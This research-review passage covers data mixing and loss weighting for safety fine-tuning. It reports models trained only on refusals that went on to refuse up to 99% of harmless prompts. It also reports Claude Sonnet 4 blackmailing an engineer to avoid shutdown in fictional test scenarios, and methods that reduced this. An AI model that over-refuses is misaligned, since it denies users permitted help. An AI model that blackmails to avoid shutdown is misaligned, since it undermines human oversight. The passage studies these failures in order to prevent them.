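Studies disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* studied two Qwen2.5 models and traced much of the disagreement to the testing method. Making the test prompts longer substantially changed the measured rate of harmful answers. Random examples may therefore have worked in one experiment and failed in another partly because of how researchers measured harm.

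### Over-refusal from narrow data

If a safety dataset contains only refusals, the model can fit it by refusing everything. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trained six aligned models on refusals in five areas: crime, hate, health, legal opinions and sexual content. For each of the 30 combinations of model and area, they made four passes over about 700 harmful prompts paired with standard refusals, with no examples of compliance.

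The trained models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but they also refused 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones, up from at most 1.4% before training. For one of the models, Gemma-3-4B, the results depended on the area.

| Area of the refusals | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 99.6% | 18.6% |
| Crime | 99.8% | 57.0% |
| Sexual content | 99.6% | 68.6% |
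| Health | 99.4% | 83.4% |
| Legal opinions | 99.2% | 90.8% |

Over-refusal was lowest for hate speech, where the original model already refused 64.6% of harmful prompts, and highest for legal opinions, where it refused only 1.0%. This is plausibly because the model's behavior had to change more for legal opinions, and it did not already distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer. All these models would have scored very well on a test that used only harmful prompts.

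This experiment used no weights, but it corresponds to weighting refusals so heavily that the other data no longer count. At weight 20, ordinary examples still have 62.5% of the total weight, so the problem should be milder. These examples help most if some resemble the prompts that the model should refuse. If all 10,000 are about mathematics, for example, they do little to teach the model which medical questions it should still answer.

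The balance between safe refusals and over-refusal can also shift abruptly. In another test, Kasliwal and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-3-4B to refuse and another to comply. They then multiplied the difference between the two copies' parameters by a chosen strength and added the result to the original model. For health questions, raising the strength from 1.0 to 1.5 increased refusals of harmless prompts from 4.2% to 40.2%, and a strength of 2.0 increased them to 89.2%. A loss weight on refusals works differently, but it could have a similar threshold, so finding that a weight of 10 is harmless wouldn't show that 20 is too.

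Their proposed method changes fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, selected for their influence on refusals. With this method, Gemma-3-4B refused 90.8% of harmful prompts and 2.8% of harmless ones in the crime case. The comparison with training on refusals alone somewhat favors the method, because they tuned its strength to keep over-refusal low and made no such adjustment to the refusal-only training.

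### How earlier training affects a small safety set

Over-refusal can also depend on what the model learned before it saw any safety data. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small two-layer networks. The networks learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, and had to infer which from four examples. Both tasks were equally common throughout balanced training, while in imbalanced training one task began with 90% of the data and fell gradually to 50%.

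The researchers then trained the networks to refuse one task and keep performing the other, which made up 10% of the new data. Networks with balanced pretraining often refused the wrong task, especially early in fine-tuning, while those with imbalanced pretraining rarely did. This difference appeared even though the comparison included only networks that had learned both tasks well.

The two groups of models processed the tasks differently. When Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second attention layer after imbalanced pretraining, accuracy on copying the first symbol fell to 2%, while accuracy on copying the last stayed at 99%. After balanced pretraining, disabling that layer reduced accuracy on both tasks. Refusal training then changed the parts of the model that each task already used, so refusals spread from one task to the other when the tasks shared a pathway.

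A loss weight cannot separate two tasks that already share a pathway. The experiment also suggests that an imbalance can be useful, since correcting it from the start would have removed the benefit. However, the networks were tiny, the tasks were artificial, and the imbalance occurred in pretraining, so the result doesn't show that a fine-tuning dataset should contain few safety examples.

In large models too, earlier training can change what the model learns from a safety dataset. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the behaviour their developer intended, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the earlier documents.

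### Which safety examples generalise

The largest published gains came from changing what the safety examples contain. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of fictional situations that encouraged misbehavior, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations. The rate at which the model gave in fell only to 15%. When they trained it on new responses that discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such data it fell to about 1%.

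A quite different dataset of three million tokens, called "difficult advice", gave the same improvement as the 85 million. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant offers careful advice, but the assistant is never tempted and takes no action of its own. The model trained on it also did better in a broader automated test of alignment. The most important step in making the data was having Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

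The first dataset's 10,000 correct examples helped little, even though they closely matched the test. Giving them more weight would have strengthened the same lesson without adding the missing reasons. This is an inference, because Kutasov and colleagues did not test token weights. Their better dataset also had more than 300 examples, around 1,000 if its conversations were about as long as the earlier transcripts.

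Varying the prompts can help even when the requests stay the same. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, describes a reinforcement learning test that added varied instructions and descriptions of irrelevant software tools to simple chat prompts. Mixing these versions with the originals led to a small but significant increase in how fast the model improved on the temptation tests.

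### One wrong label at weight 20

A fixed weight also multiplies the effect of mistakes in the safety data. Suppose one of the 300 safety examples wrongly refuses a harmless request, and the ordinary data contain 60 similar requests with proper answers. Without weights, the refusal is 1 of 61 responses to these requests. At weight 20, it accounts for 25% of their total weight. If the model cannot tell the requests apart, the resting condition derived earlier gives the refusal rates below, where focal loss uses γ = 2 and a detached weight.

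| Rule | No fixed weight | Safety examples at weight 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.6% | 25% |
| Focal loss | 20% | 41% |
| DFT | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |

If the fixed weight were above 60, the error would outweigh the correct answers, and DFT would eventually train the model to refuse every such request.

Focal loss also increases the error's share of the gradient as training proceeds. Suppose the model has learned the other 299 safety examples and gives the first token of each response a probability of 0.98, but gives the first token of the wrong refusal 0.02. Among these 300 first tokens, the error's share of the gradient is 14% under cross-entropy, 99.7% under focal loss and 0.3% under DFT. The fixed weight doesn't change these shares, because it applies equally to every safety example. With 300 examples, a developer can read them all and correct such errors before training.

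Hardness-based rules also change the effect of the fixed weight when every label is correct. Suppose each example has one deciding token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 in the safety examples and 0.9 in the ordinary ones. Combined with the fixed weight, focal loss gives these tokens weights of 19.2 and 0.01. The ordinary examples then contribute almost nothing to training on the deciding tokens, and the effective sample size falls from 1,970 to about 310.

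DFT does the opposite, reducing the weight of 20 to 0.4, less than half the 0.9 on an ordinary token. The developer would need a fixed weight of 900 to keep the intended ratio of 20 to 1 at the start of training.
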